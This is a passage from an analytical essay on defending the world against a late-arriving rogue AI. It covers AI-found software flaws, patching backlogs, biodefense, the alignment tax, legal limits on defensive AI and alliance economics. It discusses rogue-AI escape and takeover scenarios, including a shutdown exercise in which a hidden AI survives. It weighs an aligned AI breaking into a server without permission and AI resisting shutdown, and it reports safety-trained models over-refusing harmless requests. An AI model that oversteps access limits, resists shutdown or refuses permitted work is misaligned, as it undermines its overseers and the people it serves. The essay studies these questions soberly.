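In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, before attackers could get one. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead offered it to eleven large organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million worth of free use, and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

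The model found flaws that people had missed for decades. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

The May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after one month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

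Anthropic itself also searched open-source software, and by November 2, 2026, it had counted 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. Finding flaws was therefore no longer the hard part, but fixes followed slowly, as we can see by comparing Anthropic's November counts with the May counts reproduced in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list.

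| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers were patching about 100 flaws a month, so clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if nobody reported another flaw. Anthropic says several maintainers had asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so a volunteer handling 50 such reports one at a time would be busy for about two years.

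The security company VulnCheck is harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed, 15 of them since September. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checks these criticisms against Anthropic's data and finds that some rest on a misreading. It also points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

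Companies seem to fix their own code much faster than maintainers fix open-source code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in the months up to November. The businesses could change their code themselves, whereas an outsider who finds an open-source flaw has to persuade a volunteer to act. If aligned AI systems and their principals ran most of the world's infrastructure, as the reply's second premise requires, more owners could fix their code themselves. AI could also write more of the patches. Anthropic already includes a draft patch with some reports, though somebody still has to check it.

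### How long defenders have to install a fix

The restrictions on Mythos Preview seem to have kept it away from most criminals. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers eight months of malicious activity that the company detected and stopped, and all but one case involved weaker models. The report doesn't cover misuse that Anthropic missed, or misuse of other companies' models. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, built attacks on Firefox from published patches, so defenders may have little time to install them. A capable attacker can learn from a patch where the flaw was, which puts everyone who hasn't installed it in more danger than before.

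Software companies have long given each other about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports made from January 2027. In *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Zorz (2026) says the reason is that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Earlier research on human searchers suggested that such overlap was rare.

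In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap helps the defenders, but only because they fix every flaw as soon as they find it. While a flaw sits in a backlog, an attacker who also finds it can exploit it. If the chance that an attacker finds it is 10 percent a month, the chance over three months is 27 percent. The shorter deadline reduces this risk if it makes maintainers work faster. If they can't, attackers just read about the flaw sooner.

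Installing patches in a hurry can also cause outages. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes a week in November 2026 when outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

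One outage is thin evidence, but there is reason to expect more if AI increases the number of patches. Suppose one patch in a thousand breaks something important. A power company that installs 200 patches a year will have such a failure about every five years. If AI finds ten times as many flaws and the number of patches rises to match, the company will have about two failures a year unless it gets better at testing. AI can help with testing, for instance by running each patch on a copy of the company's systems first. Without better testing, the company might reasonably install patches more slowly, which would leave it open to attack for longer.

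### What a proof covers

Defenders could avoid the race to patch if they wrote software without flaws. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. The proof covers every possible input, unlike tests, which try only some.

Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most software. The best-known one covers seL4, the core of a small operating system, which researchers in Australia verified in 2009. The proof took about 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code, or about $460 per line if a person-year costs $200,000. At that price, verifying the core of Linux, which has more than 30 million lines, would cost about $14 billion. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of research mathematics, and they should make proofs about software much cheaper too. If the price fell a thousandfold,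 the Linux proof would cost $14 million. But programmers would probably have to rewrite much of the code first, because it wasn't designed to be easy to verify.

In the essay that Kokotajlo reposted with his comments, Buterin expects that developers will eventually find all the important bugs in a program before they release it. He supports this with a chart, made with an AI research tool, that shows bugs per thousand lines of code falling over time. The chart isn't strong evidence, because the total number of bugs can still rise if people write more code. Buterin accepts that they will write more code for programs where security matters little, but he thinks they will be stricter with the systems that keep people alive.

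Buterin's other exception is more serious. Human intentions are complicated, so a specification can leave out something important. In 2017 the security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to make Wi-Fi devices reuse an encryption key, which let an attacker read some of their traffic. Other researchers had proved years earlier that this part of Wi-Fi was secure. Their proofs were correct but did not cover the case where a device installs the same key twice. AI could help people look for such omissions, but nobody can prove that a specification includes everything they care about.

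A proof about a program also assumes that the computer works as its designers say. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a family of flaws in most modern processors. These chips predict what a program will do next and start the work early. That early work leaves traces that can reveal secrets such as passwords to another program, even if the first program has no bugs. Buterin therefore wants chips that people can inspect, made in factories designed with inspection in mind. Even if such factories opened tomorrow, replacing the world's existing chips would take many years.

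Old equipment is a problem for ordinary patches too. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers fixed it, but each device is safe only once its manufacturer passes on the fix and somebody installs it. If two billion devices have the flaw and 99 percent get the fix, 20 million remain open to attack. Owners can protect some old machines by putting a newer one in front of them to filter their network traffic. A verified filter could be quite small and far cheaper than replacing old equipment such as every pump controller in a waterworks.

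Verified software also doesn't help if an employee lets the attacker in. The theft from Binance in October 2026 began with a fake job interview. AI can help protect people against deception too. At one Glasswing partner, a bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Buterin wants everyone to have their own AI that warns them about deception, and cites a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams on the user's phone. Organizations can also limit what one deceived person can do. If a liar has a 10 percent chance of fooling any one employee, requiring two to approve a transfer could cut the risk to 1 percent, though the reduction would be smaller if the same lie tended to fool both.

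### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, hard to solve. Nobody has proved that they are hard, so verification can show that a program follows an encryption standard exactly, but not that the standard is safe.

In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography and reported them to the US government. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Anthropic's *Security* page also lists a joint statement, dated three days earlier, on the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

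A broken encryption method would be much worse than an ordinary flaw because it would make millions of correctly written programs insecure at once. Replacing it would take years. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a standard method for checking that nobody has altered a file, was weaker than believed, but the main web browsers didn't stop accepting website certificates that relied on it until 2017. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once it learns how to break the encryption.

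Still, the leading companies found and reported these weaknesses before anyone is known to have used them, which is encouraging. If the incumbents keep doing most of the world's mathematical research, they will probably find most such weaknesses first. They then have to replace the old methods before a latecomer finds the same weaknesses.

### Stopping a disease from spreading

Defenses against disease have a useful threshold that defenses against hacking lack. Let R be the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1, however many people the attacker infected at the start. With R at 0.8, for example, 1,000 initial infections lead to about 5,000 cases in total.

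Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut R by a factor of 4, and that fast tests could cut it by another factor of 3 by letting people know to stay home within hours of infection. A mild boost to the immune system might add a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut R by a factor of 18. That is just enough to contain measles, one of the most contagious diseases, which has an R of about 12 to 18 among people with no immunity.

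These are rough guesses, and they assume that nearly everybody has the equipment. Suppose instead that clean air cuts infections fourfold in schools, offices and shops, but half of all infections happen in homes without filters. Clean air then reduces R only 1.6-fold, and the three measures together reduce it about sevenfold. Measles would still spread, but the original strain of Covid-19, with an R of about 3, would not.

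A commenter in the discussion Kokotajlo started guessed that fewer than 1 percent of people would be prepared. That may be right if every household has to buy its own filters. But most people in rich countries are safe from cholera without ever thinking about it, because governments built waterworks and sewers.

Equipment to clean indoor air would be affordable. A portable air filter for one room costs about $200, so a billion of them would cost $200 billion, plus electricity and replacement parts. That is about a fifth of what the world now spends on AI chips and data centers in a year. Factories that made 100 million a year would need ten years to produce them, so production would have to start long before a rogue AI appeared. Some buildings could instead use ultraviolet lamps, which kill germs in the air.

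Protective masks are cheaper and quicker. A reusable respirator costs around $30, so equipping a billion essential workers would cost around $30 billion. Governments would have to buy most of them in advance, since in 2020 mask factories took months to catch up with demand. With a stockpile, the people who run power stations, hospitals and food supplies could keep working even during a very deadly epidemic.

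Early detection makes every other measure more effective. If infections double every three days, detecting the disease when it has reached one person in 100,000, instead of one in 1,000, gives about 20 more days to respond. Ordinary PCR tests look for genetic sequences that somebody has already identified, so they would miss a new virus. To find one, laboratories would have to read all the genetic material in samples of sewage or air. A thousand monitoring sites in cities and airports would cost $2 billion a year if each cost $2 million. A country that already had the laboratories could probably set up the sites within a year or two.

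Vaccines take a long time to develop and distribute. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first countries began giving people approved vaccines that December. A year later, more than 40 percent of the world's people still hadn't had a dose. Health agencies now hope to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new disease. AI could design one faster, but testing it and then making and delivering billions of doses would still take time.

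A vaccine that takes 100 days would arrive too late if nothing else slowed the disease. Starting from one case, infections that doubled every three days would in theory outnumber the world's population by day 100. If masks and air filters stretched the doubling time to ten days, there would be only about 1,000 infections by then. Vaccines that arrive in 100 days are therefore far more useful if the filters are already installed.

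These defenses wouldn't stop every biological attack. Filters don't protect crops, and a poison or a germ can kill people without passing between them. Mirror bacteria might survive in soil and water, where nobody could filter them out.

### Guarding the targets or hunting the attackers

Buterin prefers strengthening defenses to hunting down potential attackers, for political as well as practical reasons. Defenses such as better filters and safer software don't give anyone the power to watch everybody. People who think a single invention could destroy civilization often conclude that one government or organization must have that power, but Buterin replies that this can't work in a world with several competing powers.

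Kokotajlo thinks people sometimes have to hunt down attackers, and that hardening can't handle some threats, including superintelligence. If an unaligned AI already controlled the American and Chinese economies, France could have an unhackable power grid and still lose to an army of robots. He says hardening could prevent a sudden victory without stopping the AI from winning the war.

A late rogue AI wouldn't have such an army unless the incumbents let it grow, which is a good reason to look for it early. Hardening gives them more time to find it. With the 5 percent monthly chance of detection from the earlier example, they would have a 26 percent chance of finding it within six months and 71 percent within two years. Defenses that force the rogue to prepare for two years instead of six months would therefore nearly triple the chance of catching it before it attacks, even if they couldn't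 withstand the attack.

The two approaches suit different threats. A patch protects against every attacker who would have used that flaw, including attackers nobody knows about. For mirror bacteria, against which there may be no affordable defense, it makes more sense to watch the few laboratories that could make them. Some measures combine the two approaches. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, for example, obstructs attackers and may also reveal who they are.

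### Will anyone build the defenses in time?

Yudkowsky doubts that people build defenses before they need them, even when they could. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, replied to Kokotajlo's post by asking where he could find the AI that talks people out of psychosis caused by AI, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid-19, governments neither shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested heavily in defenses against the next pandemic.

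In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin suggested that the response to Covid-19 was muddled because the disease was just severe enough for people to argue about it. If it had killed 45 percent of the people it infected, he thought, everyone would have agreed to close everything in January and February 2020. If it had been as mild as flu, nobody would have cared. For years, the danger from a late rogue AI may likewise be serious enough to worry experts but not obvious enough to make voters pay for air filters.

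Project Glasswing is partly a counterexample to Yudkowsky's view. Anthropic and its partners started fixing software flaws before criminals had a comparable model, and some of them had strong commercial reasons to do so. But the unpatched open-source flaws support his view, since everyone relies on that software and few people pay to maintain it. Companies may also neglect defenses against disease, because a business that cleans its air protects many people who aren't its customers.

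Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more hopeful. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, instead of relying on keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands. They think restrictions can delay access by a few months at most, because freely available models trail the best ones by only that long. A strategy that depends on restrictions also fails everywhere at once if somebody finds a much cheaper way to train a model.

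Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. For years, fuzzers have been better than people at finding many kinds of flaw, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. This is reasonable evidence that a powerful public tool can favor defense. But such tools missed the FFmpeg flaw in five million passes, so a new generation of AI can still set off another race between attackers and defenders to find flaws in software that seemed well tested.

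Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. They say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies also need help finding their security flaws, and that rewards for reporting flaws should cover more than technology companies' products. They recommend defending against biological attacks with better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

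Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the lack of progress on resilience to the number of people who have to cooperate. A president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of local organizations to change what they do, and they admit that the US government is bad at this. They are writing about people who misuse AI, but a rogue AI that comes later could attack the same neglected hospitals and water plants.

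## Does caution cost aligned AI its lead?

Aligned AI may cost more to build than unaligned AI, and researchers call this extra cost the safety tax or alignment tax. Aligned AI may also have to work more slowly and avoid methods that a rogue AI would use. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. If there is no tax, an aligned system performs just as well, so nobody has a reason to build an unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless.

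### What the tax consists of

Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, splits the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The aligned model may do worse at some tasks, developing it takes extra money and work, and aligning it delays its release.

Leike suggests measuring worse performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to try every task twice and keep the better answer to match an unaligned one, it needs twice as much computing, a tax of 100 percent. Incumbents with 99 times a rogue's computing could easily absorb that tax in a fight. But Leike thinks that in a competitive market, a company could lose many customers because of even a 10 percent tax.

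Leike's example for the other two parts is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guesses that it cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost doesn't depend on the model's size, so it should be a smaller share of a bigger model's cost. The work took about nine months the first time and later about three, because OpenAI could reuse its data and software. But he expects these methods to stop working on sufficiently capable models, so the delay could grow again.

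Which disadvantage of caution matters most depends on the situation. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, which divides the disadvantages in a similar way, points out that a slow method of alignment may be good enough if the world is changing slowly.

An aligned AI can also be at a disadvantage once it is running, because people have to approve what it does. Suppose an AI takes one second to choose an action and a person takes ten minutes to approve it. If every action needs approval, the AI works about 600 times more slowly. If one action in a hundred needs it, the AI works about seven times more slowly. People could reduce the delay further by approving some actions in advance, such as disconnecting their own servers. Wei Dai objects that a deferential AI will inherit its user's mistakes, which would be a similar disadvantage in long-term planning. Finally, an aligned AI won't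 use some strategies, such as threatening to release a plague.

Some of these losses happen only once, while others build up. Suppose a company needs a year to build each generation of AI. If safety work delays only the first generation, by three months, the company stays three months behind where it would have been. If the work adds three months to every generation, then in five years the company builds four generations instead of five. If AI does the research and each generation is 10 percent worse at designing the next, the losses can multiply, leaving the fifth generation about 41 percent worse than it would have been.

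Leike thinks a high alignment tax is more tolerable when the AI is doing alignment research. If that research would normally cost 1 percent as much as a new model, a 1,000 percent tax would raise it to only 11 percent.

### What safety training does to test scores

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In the main test, the researchers trained s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. One version of the examples contained long reasoning, and the other contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The researchers then tested the model on two sets of mathematics problems and one of advanced science questions.

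| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With long safety examples added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model much safer, but it lost more ability than it had gained from reasoning training. The longer examples reduced its ability less, but they also improved its safety less.

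The loss varied between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one percentage point on the science questions after training on the long examples, but it still gave harmful answers 42 percent of the time, down from 51 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a closely related model had written the examples. Their method was crude, with at most 15 minutes of safety training on eight chips for s1.1-32B, so a careful developer could probably do better.

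Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, did do better. During training, safety examples push the model's parameters in one direction, g_s, and reasoning examples push them in another, g_r. If the two directions partly oppose each other, the method replaces the safety direction with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is negative when the directions conflict. The formula removes the part of the safety change that would undo the reasoning change. For example, if g_s is (2, −1) and g_r is (0, 1), the formula gives (2, 0). A small enough step in this new direction does almost no harm to reasoning.

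The method was tested on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The largest, DeepSeek-R1, went from 86.6 to 85.3 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while its score for safe reasoning rose from 38 to 73 percent. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 73.4 to 73.8 percent on average across five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 65.5 to 64.8 percent, with a larger fall, from 39.8 to 33.7 percent, on one of the coding tests.

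The 7-billion-parameter model also became much too cautious. Before safety training, it refused about 5 percent of a set of harmless requests, many of which looked harmful. Afterwards it refused 48 percent. Extra training on harmless requests brought this down to 22 percent but slightly weakened the model's protection against harmful ones. Such refusals could seriously hinder the aligned AI that came first, because a lot of defensive work looks like an attack. Fixing a software flaw often requires showing how to exploit it, and vaccine researchers have to study dangerous viruses.

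Other methods aim to lower the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding artificial documents to the text a model first learns from, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities.

Sometimes the alignment tax is negative, meaning that alignment makes a model more useful. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Leike explains that models without such training are hard to use because they aren't trying to help. But he notes that this comparison doesn't account for refusals of legitimate requests. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and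 more people adopted those rivals, though the products also differed in other ways.

These results suggest that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests needn't reduce its capability much. They are weak evidence about how much would be lost in making an AGI that never seeks power, which is a harder problem and may need quite different methods. Kokotajlo expects that aligning an AGI will set a company back by more than three months. He gave this estimate in an online comment without a calculation, and nobody has measured the delay. He was worried about close rivals, against whom he thought a six-month lag could be fatal. A three-month delay would use up only a twelfth of a three-year lead over a newcomer.

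### What the law forbids a defender to do

A rogue AI can break into servers, deceive people and hire helpers with stolen money. An aligned AI's owner may have to answer in court for what it does, so the AI can't fight back in the same way.

The main legal question is often whether the owner of a computer consents. If a company asks a defensive AI to remove a rogue AI from its servers, that is usually legal. If the owner refuses or doesn't reply, probably only the police or another public authority could act, and their powers differ from country to country. A rogue that paid for its computers and had not yet broken any law would be even harder to stop.

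The law can permit drastic measures, but it takes time. In early March 2021 Microsoft disclosed flaws in its Exchange email software, which hackers had used to install back doors on many thousands of servers. About six weeks later, a US court let the FBI delete back doors from hundreds of American machines without asking the owners first. A rogue AI that doubled its computing power every week would have 64 times as much after six weeks, and some of its copies might be in countries where the court had no authority.

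The incumbents could avoid much of this delay by getting consent in advance. Cloud companies' contracts could allow them to stop any program that appears to be a rogue AI. If the incumbents owned 90 percent of the world's computing, they would need a court's help mainly with the other 10 percent. Governments could also prepare emergency procedures, or run defensive AI themselves, since armies and security services have wider powers than companies. But an AI with those powers would be more dangerous if it turned out to be unaligned.

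Obeying the law also has advantages. An aligned AI can help its owners borrow money openly, hire thousands of people and buy chips directly from the manufacturer. If it finds a rogue AI, it can warn the police and other companies, who have reason to believe a source they know. A rogue AI has to do without most of this or get it by fraud. Criminals can also lose much of what they steal. When hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, investigators and companies quickly froze about $3 billion of it. For these reasons, the law is more likely to slow defenders down than to leave them short of resources.

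### Choosing to fail

Some developers want restraint that goes beyond the law. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models, which must fail a task rather than break the rules to complete it. The models must not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). The code also takes priority over users' wishes and bans cyberattacks absolutely, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

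Suppose an AI that follows such rules finds a rogue on a foreign hospital's server at night, and nobody at the hospital answers the phone. The AI could break in and delete the rogue, but the rules would require it to report what it had found and wait. The rogue might escape in the meantime.

But an AI that breaks into computers when it thinks it must will sometimes be wrong. If the incumbents run a million AI agents and each makes one such decision a day, an error rate of one in a million means one wrongful break-in a day on average. People would also find it harder to recognize a rogue AI if aligned systems sometimes behaved like one. The rule against evading shutdown seems worth keeping despite its disadvantages for a similar reason, since an AI that resists shutdown for good reasons looks much like one that resists for bad ones. A strict ban on breaking into computers is harder to defend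 in a real emergency, and a government could keep a few closely supervised systems for emergency break-ins.

Bishop notes that Microsoft published its draft while Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development. If all the leading companies slow down equally, none loses ground to the others, but they can still lose ground to a newcomer outside the agreement.

### When competitors won't pay

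A company with a high safety tax may fall behind one with a lower tax. Some developers have therefore made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

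The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

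Such flexibility is reasonable to a degree, because if the most careful company stops, a careless one may build the first AGI, making the early systems less likely to be aligned. But if every company may relax when another does, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

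The danger from late newcomers is a poor reason to relax safeguards. If three more months of safety work would cut the chance that a leader's AI is unaligned from 20 to 10 percent, and raise the chance of losing to a later unaligned AI by one percentage point, the leader should do the work. The case for delay is weaker when a rival is two months behind, because the rival may release an unaligned AI during those three months. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down by itself without help from regulators. Rules that required the same safety work from all the leading companies would remove much of the pressure to skip it.

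### Turning off the defenders

The most drastic form of caution is to shut down every AI. In a scenario exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, the players did this by unplugging the servers around the world after an AI openly went rogue. The players included well-known AI researchers and people who had worked in government.

According to one of the players, they lost anyway. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very smart AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also turned off every AI that might have been able to compete with it. At the end, most of them agreed that the hidden AI could probably outmaneuver everyone else and find a way to expand its power, perhaps by hacking or by manipulating people.

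The exercise proves very little about what would really happen, because the players decided the outcome by discussing it, so the result reflects their opinions about superintelligence. Even if their judgment was good, one exercise can't show whether such a rogue AI would win 30 percent of the time or 90 percent. A faster shutdown might have caught the rogue AI.

The exercise is more useful as a warning that governments could panic and switch off the AI systems defending them, much as antibiotics kill the gut bacteria that keep pathogens out. But the players might have had good reason to do it if they couldn't tell which systems were safe. Governments could prepare by keeping some older, thoroughly tested AI systems on isolated computers, ready to use if they have to turn off the rest.

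### How much tax a lead can absorb

If aligned AI needs k times as much computing as a rogue AI to do the same work, it stays ahead as long as it has more than k times the rogue's computing. For example, if it has 99 times the rogue's computing and needs 10 times as much for the same work, it can still do 9.9 times as much work as the rogue.

In an emergency, the incumbents' advantage depends on how much computing they can actually use against the rogue, compared with how much the rogue has. In the earlier example, the incumbents reserved 0.9 percent of the world's computing for defense. Against a newcomer that could first afford AGI one year after the leaders, that reserve could absorb only about a threefold tax. The limit rises to about 18-fold if the newcomer is two years behind and about 110-fold if it is three years behind. A tenfold tax would therefore be disastrous against a newcomer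 one year behind, unless the incumbents could quickly switch more chips to defense, but quite manageable against one three years behind.

A tax that slows research uses up the lead gradually. Suppose the incumbents are H years of progress ahead, and safety work makes each step take a fraction p longer. A rogue that makes progress at the full, untaxed speed catches up after

H(1 + p)/p years

If a newcomer advances as fast as the incumbents would without safety work, a three-year lead lasts 33 years when safety work adds 10 percent to the incumbents' development time, 15 years when it adds 25 percent, and six years when it doubles the time. If the incumbents stop completely, the lead lasts three years, so they could pause for a year or two if they had to, provided they kept looking for rogues in the meantime. These figures are pessimistic for the incumbents, because a newcomer with a tiny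 share of the world's computing probably couldn't keep up that speed.

Neither calculation covers an attack that needs only a fixed amount of skill and computing power, such as designing a deadly virus. If the incumbents have three years to prepare for such an attack and spend six months waiting for approvals, they lose a sixth of their time. They can save time by starting on air filters and software patches while testing their most powerful AI, because much of that work doesn't require that AI.

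## Would aligned AIs with rival owners unite against a rogue?

Two AI systems can be perfectly aligned and still fight each other, as loyal soldiers in opposing armies do. If the American and Chinese governments each wanted to weaken the other, their aligned AI systems would help them do it. Whether aligned systems unite against a rogue AI therefore depends mostly on whether the companies and governments they serve want to. If the aligned systems fight the rogue separately, they lose most of the benefit of their numbers, as Lanchester's laws suggest.

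### Who pays to stop it?

Suppose a rogue AI will do $10 billion of damage to each of two rival companies, A and B, unless somebody spends $12 billion to find it and shut it down. If both companies agree to pay, they split the bill. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how much better or worse off each company would be than if nobody stopped the rogue. It uses the same kind of payoffs as *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, notes on military spending from the University of Warwick.

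| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A +4, B +4 | A −2, B +10 |
| A doesn't pay | A +10, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

A is better off not paying, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither pays, even though both would be better off splitting the bill.

If stopping the rogue costs only $6 billion, either company would gain $4 billion by paying for everything, but each would rather the other paid. If they can't communicate, both behave alike, and neither could do better by changing its odds of paying, then each pays with probability 4/7. That leaves an 18 percent chance that neither pays.

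To fight the rogue together, the companies may also have to share data about their networks, which could reveal their customers, security weaknesses and details of their AI. In the $6 billion case, splitting the bill saves each company $3 billion. If exposing its data would cost a company more than that, it would rather fight alone.

A might even suspect that the "rogue" is B's weapon. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance of this and that, if so, working with B would leave A $20 billion worse off. Joint defense would lose A $1.1 billion on average, while fighting alone would still gain it $4 billion. Such suspicions are plausible. In 2018 Russian military hackers attacked the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program designed to look North Korean.

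### Why the biggest ally pays most

Military alliances have a similar problem, because an army that deters an attack on one member usually protects the others too. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) showed in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that if each country considers only its own interests, it stops spending when another dollar of defense is worth less than a dollar to itself, even if that defense would be worth far more to the alliance as a whole. Similarly, suppose an extra $1 billion spent searching for rogue AI would save each of five companies $400 million. They would save $2 billion in total, but no company would pay for the search alone.

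In the simplest version of the model, the country that wants the most defense pays for all of it. If a large country wants ten divisions and its small ally wants four, the large one provides ten and the small one provides none. Real alliances are less extreme. In 1964 the United States spent 9 percent of its national output on defense, and Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. Across 14 NATO countries, the rank correlation between economic size and the share of output spent on defense was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

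That is modest evidence from so few countries. But the biggest exception was Portugal, which had one of the smallest economies and spent 7.7 percent while fighting to keep its colony of Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73.

This suggests that the concentration of AI computing in a few companies has an advantage. A company that stands to lose a third of everything a rogue could destroy has good reason to pay for a lot of defense, even if nobody helps. If there were a hundred equal companies, each might wait for another to pay for it.

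Olson and Zeckhauser also point out that allies may stop free-riding in an all-out war. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces grew. Allies that distrust each other may also keep larger forces in case they fight each other later, and they can use those forces against the common enemy. Rival AI companies and governments will defend themselves against each other's hackers, and many of those defenses should also work against a rogue.

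Allies can't easily punish a member that doesn't contribute, because if they abandon it, the enemy may capture it and grow stronger. A cloud company with poor security could exploit this, since a rogue AI that took over its chips would also endanger its rivals.

### Coalitions that formed too late

Many scholars of international relations expect countries to unite against any state that threatens to dominate the rest, which is called balancing. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested this idea with eight case studies from outside modern Europe, including Assyria, Rome and ancient China. They found that one state often came to dominate anyway.

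Kaufman and colleagues give several possible reasons. Countries far from the danger leave the fighting to those nearby, and some join the rising power in return for a share of its gains. Countries may also be unsure which rival is most dangerous, so an alliance against one may help another to dominate. The rising state can make these problems worse by offering its opponents separate deals.

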